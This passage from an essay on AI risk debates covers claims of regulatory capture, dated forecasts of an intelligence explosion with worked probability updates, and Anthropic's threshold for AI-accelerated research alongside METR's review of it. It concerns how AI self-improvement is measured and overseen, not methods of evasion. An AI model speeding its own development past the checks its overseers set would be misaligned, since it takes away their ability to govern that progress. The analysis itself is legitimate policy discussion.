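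Sacks's objection has some merit however dangerous AI is. Rich companies can afford testers and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and Anthropic would help write rules that its rivals must follow. Sam similarly sees a coordinated slowdown as collusion that would be improper in other circumstances. But a company can profit from a rule that is also needed, and a waiting period would hurt the leading companies most. The objection is a better argument for having someone independent write and enforce the rules than for having no rules. It also shows that the agreement is limited to people who already accept that AI is dangerous enough to slow down.

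### Whether events will force a verdict

Agreed measurements have already made parts of these disputes easier to study, which is a reason to expect more reframing. But AI, unlike the ether, may soon do something that answers the original questions. Dated forecasts help to answer them. Kokotajlo predicts that AI will automate its own development within about three years. Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

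Such forecasts will help settle the dispute about timing, though perhaps not completely. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 50%, and Erdil puts it at 20%. Someone who finds the two forecasts equally credible now should put about 71% on Kokotajlo's view if the explosion happens by then (0.5/0.7), and about 62% on Erdil's if it doesn't (0.8/1.3).

Years without a disaster are even weaker evidence in the dispute over catastrophe. Someone who in 2023 gave a 20% chance of disaster by 2100, spread evenly over the years, should still give about 18.5% if nothing has happened by 2030. Only someone who expected the disaster early would have to change their estimate much. A serious accident would change people's minds faster, but the break-ins Sam describes show that people can interpret the same accident as carelessness or as a warning.

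Policy also sets deadlines. Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its investigation, thinks the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had passed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

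Here the parties agreed on a measure in advance but still disagree about how to read the result. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values above and below two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the central estimate as a sign that events are several months ahead of "AI 2027". Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had made a sceptic's case against the same idea weeks earlier.

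Somebody at Anthropic still has to decide whether the threshold applies, and a government may have to decide whether to allow a training run. Such a decision would be a closure in McMullin's sense, like the bans on saccharin, because it would settle what people do without settling how dangerous AI is. An outsider drew this comparison and those with Turing and the physicists' truce, but AI researchers themselves made the link with evolutionary biology when they adopted Price's equation, and Narayanan and Kapoor made the comparison with electricity.
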